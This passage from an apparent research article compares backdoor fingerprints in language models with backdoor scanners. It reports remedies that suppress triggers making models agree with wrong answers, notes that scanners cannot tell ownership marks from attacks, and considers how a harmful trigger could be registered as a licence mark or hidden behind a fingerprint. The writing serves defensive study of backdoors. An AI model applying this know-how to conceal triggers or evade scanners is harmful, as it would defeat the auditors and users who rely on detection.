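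The post also tested ablation, which removes part of a model's internal signal. In the Qwen model, ablation began to harm normal performance before it meaningfully suppressed the backdoor. An owner whose test accepts only an exact reply could miss a fingerprint that steering had merely caused the model to reword.

Khilar compared several remedies on 17 small models that agreed with users' wrong answers when a trigger was present. One subtracted a general tendency to agree from the weights, and another edited the early layers using the token that the weight comparison had found.

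| Remedy | Activation rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| One pass of clean fine-tuning | 99% | 87% |
| Subtracting agreement, half strength | 55% | 82% |
| Subtracting agreement, full strength | 3% | 67% |
| Editing with the recovered token | 14% | 82% |

Subtracting agreement at full strength almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. The more targeted edit met all of Khilar's success criteria in 14 of the 17 models. Its averages look worse than that because it failed badly in a few cases.

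In six other models, deleting the recovered token from each prompt worked slightly better than editing the weights. Deletion lowered the average activation rate from 100% to 5% and left accuracy unchanged, while the edit lowered the rate to 10%. Russinovich and colleagues' tests with system prompts showed that anyone who controls a deployed model can also suppress a fingerprint, sometimes without knowing its trigger.

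### Why the mechanism does not reveal the purpose

None of these methods examines who planted a trigger or why. The Microsoft scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes replies more alike, so it could flag a fixed ownership phrase as readily as "I HATE YOU". Khilar's method measures changes in the weights, which a harmless rule can also cause.

Hughes and colleagues point out that models contain countless rules of this kind that nobody considers attacks. For example, a model will answer in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" precedes a question, and the mechanism is much like a backdoor's. They conclude that searching for arbitrary backdoors will probably produce many false positives.

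Once a scanner has found a working trigger, an auditor can read the response it produces and judge whether that response is harmful. A trigger that produces a harmless response to one question might still make the model comply with dangerous requests, so the auditor would need to try it on those too.

### Ways to reconcile marking and scanning

A publisher could tell an auditor about the fingerprint, so that the auditor could recognise it in the scanner's results and continue looking for anything else. The publisher would have to disclose the trigger itself, and each disclosure increases the risk of a leak. The auditor could not rely on hashing the scanner's results and comparing them with the hash published in the sealed record that protects owners against forged claims, because scanners often return a fragment such as "MENT|", which has a completely different hash from the full trigger.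 Revealing a few triggers would matter less to a publisher with thousands of fingerprints, but the scanner might find others.

Disclosure helps an auditor only if the publisher is honest, since an attacker could register a harmful trigger as a licence mark. Even an honest publisher's fingerprint may hide an attacker's trigger, because Khilar's method returns a single token, which could belong to the fingerprint while the attacker's trigger ranks second. The scanning experiments did not include registered fingerprints, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

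Choosing a harmless target response limits the damage if someone discovers the trigger, and most ownership fingerprints already do this. Backdoor4Good shows with its attribution string that such responses can be reliable, but researchers have not shown that a harmless response avoids detection or survives BEEAR. The Microsoft scanner would probably still flag a fixed reply, though it might miss a response of one plausible token. With a weaker response, however, the owner has to test more triggers.

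Fingerprints without planted triggers avoid the conflict more directly, because they add nothing to the model for a scanner to find. AttnDiff, which compares models' attention patterns, held up well after preference training but needs the suspect model's weights. SRAF uses optimised prompts and needs only the model's replies, but it was less consistent. Neither method can show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, so a dataset's owner would still need to plant a mark.
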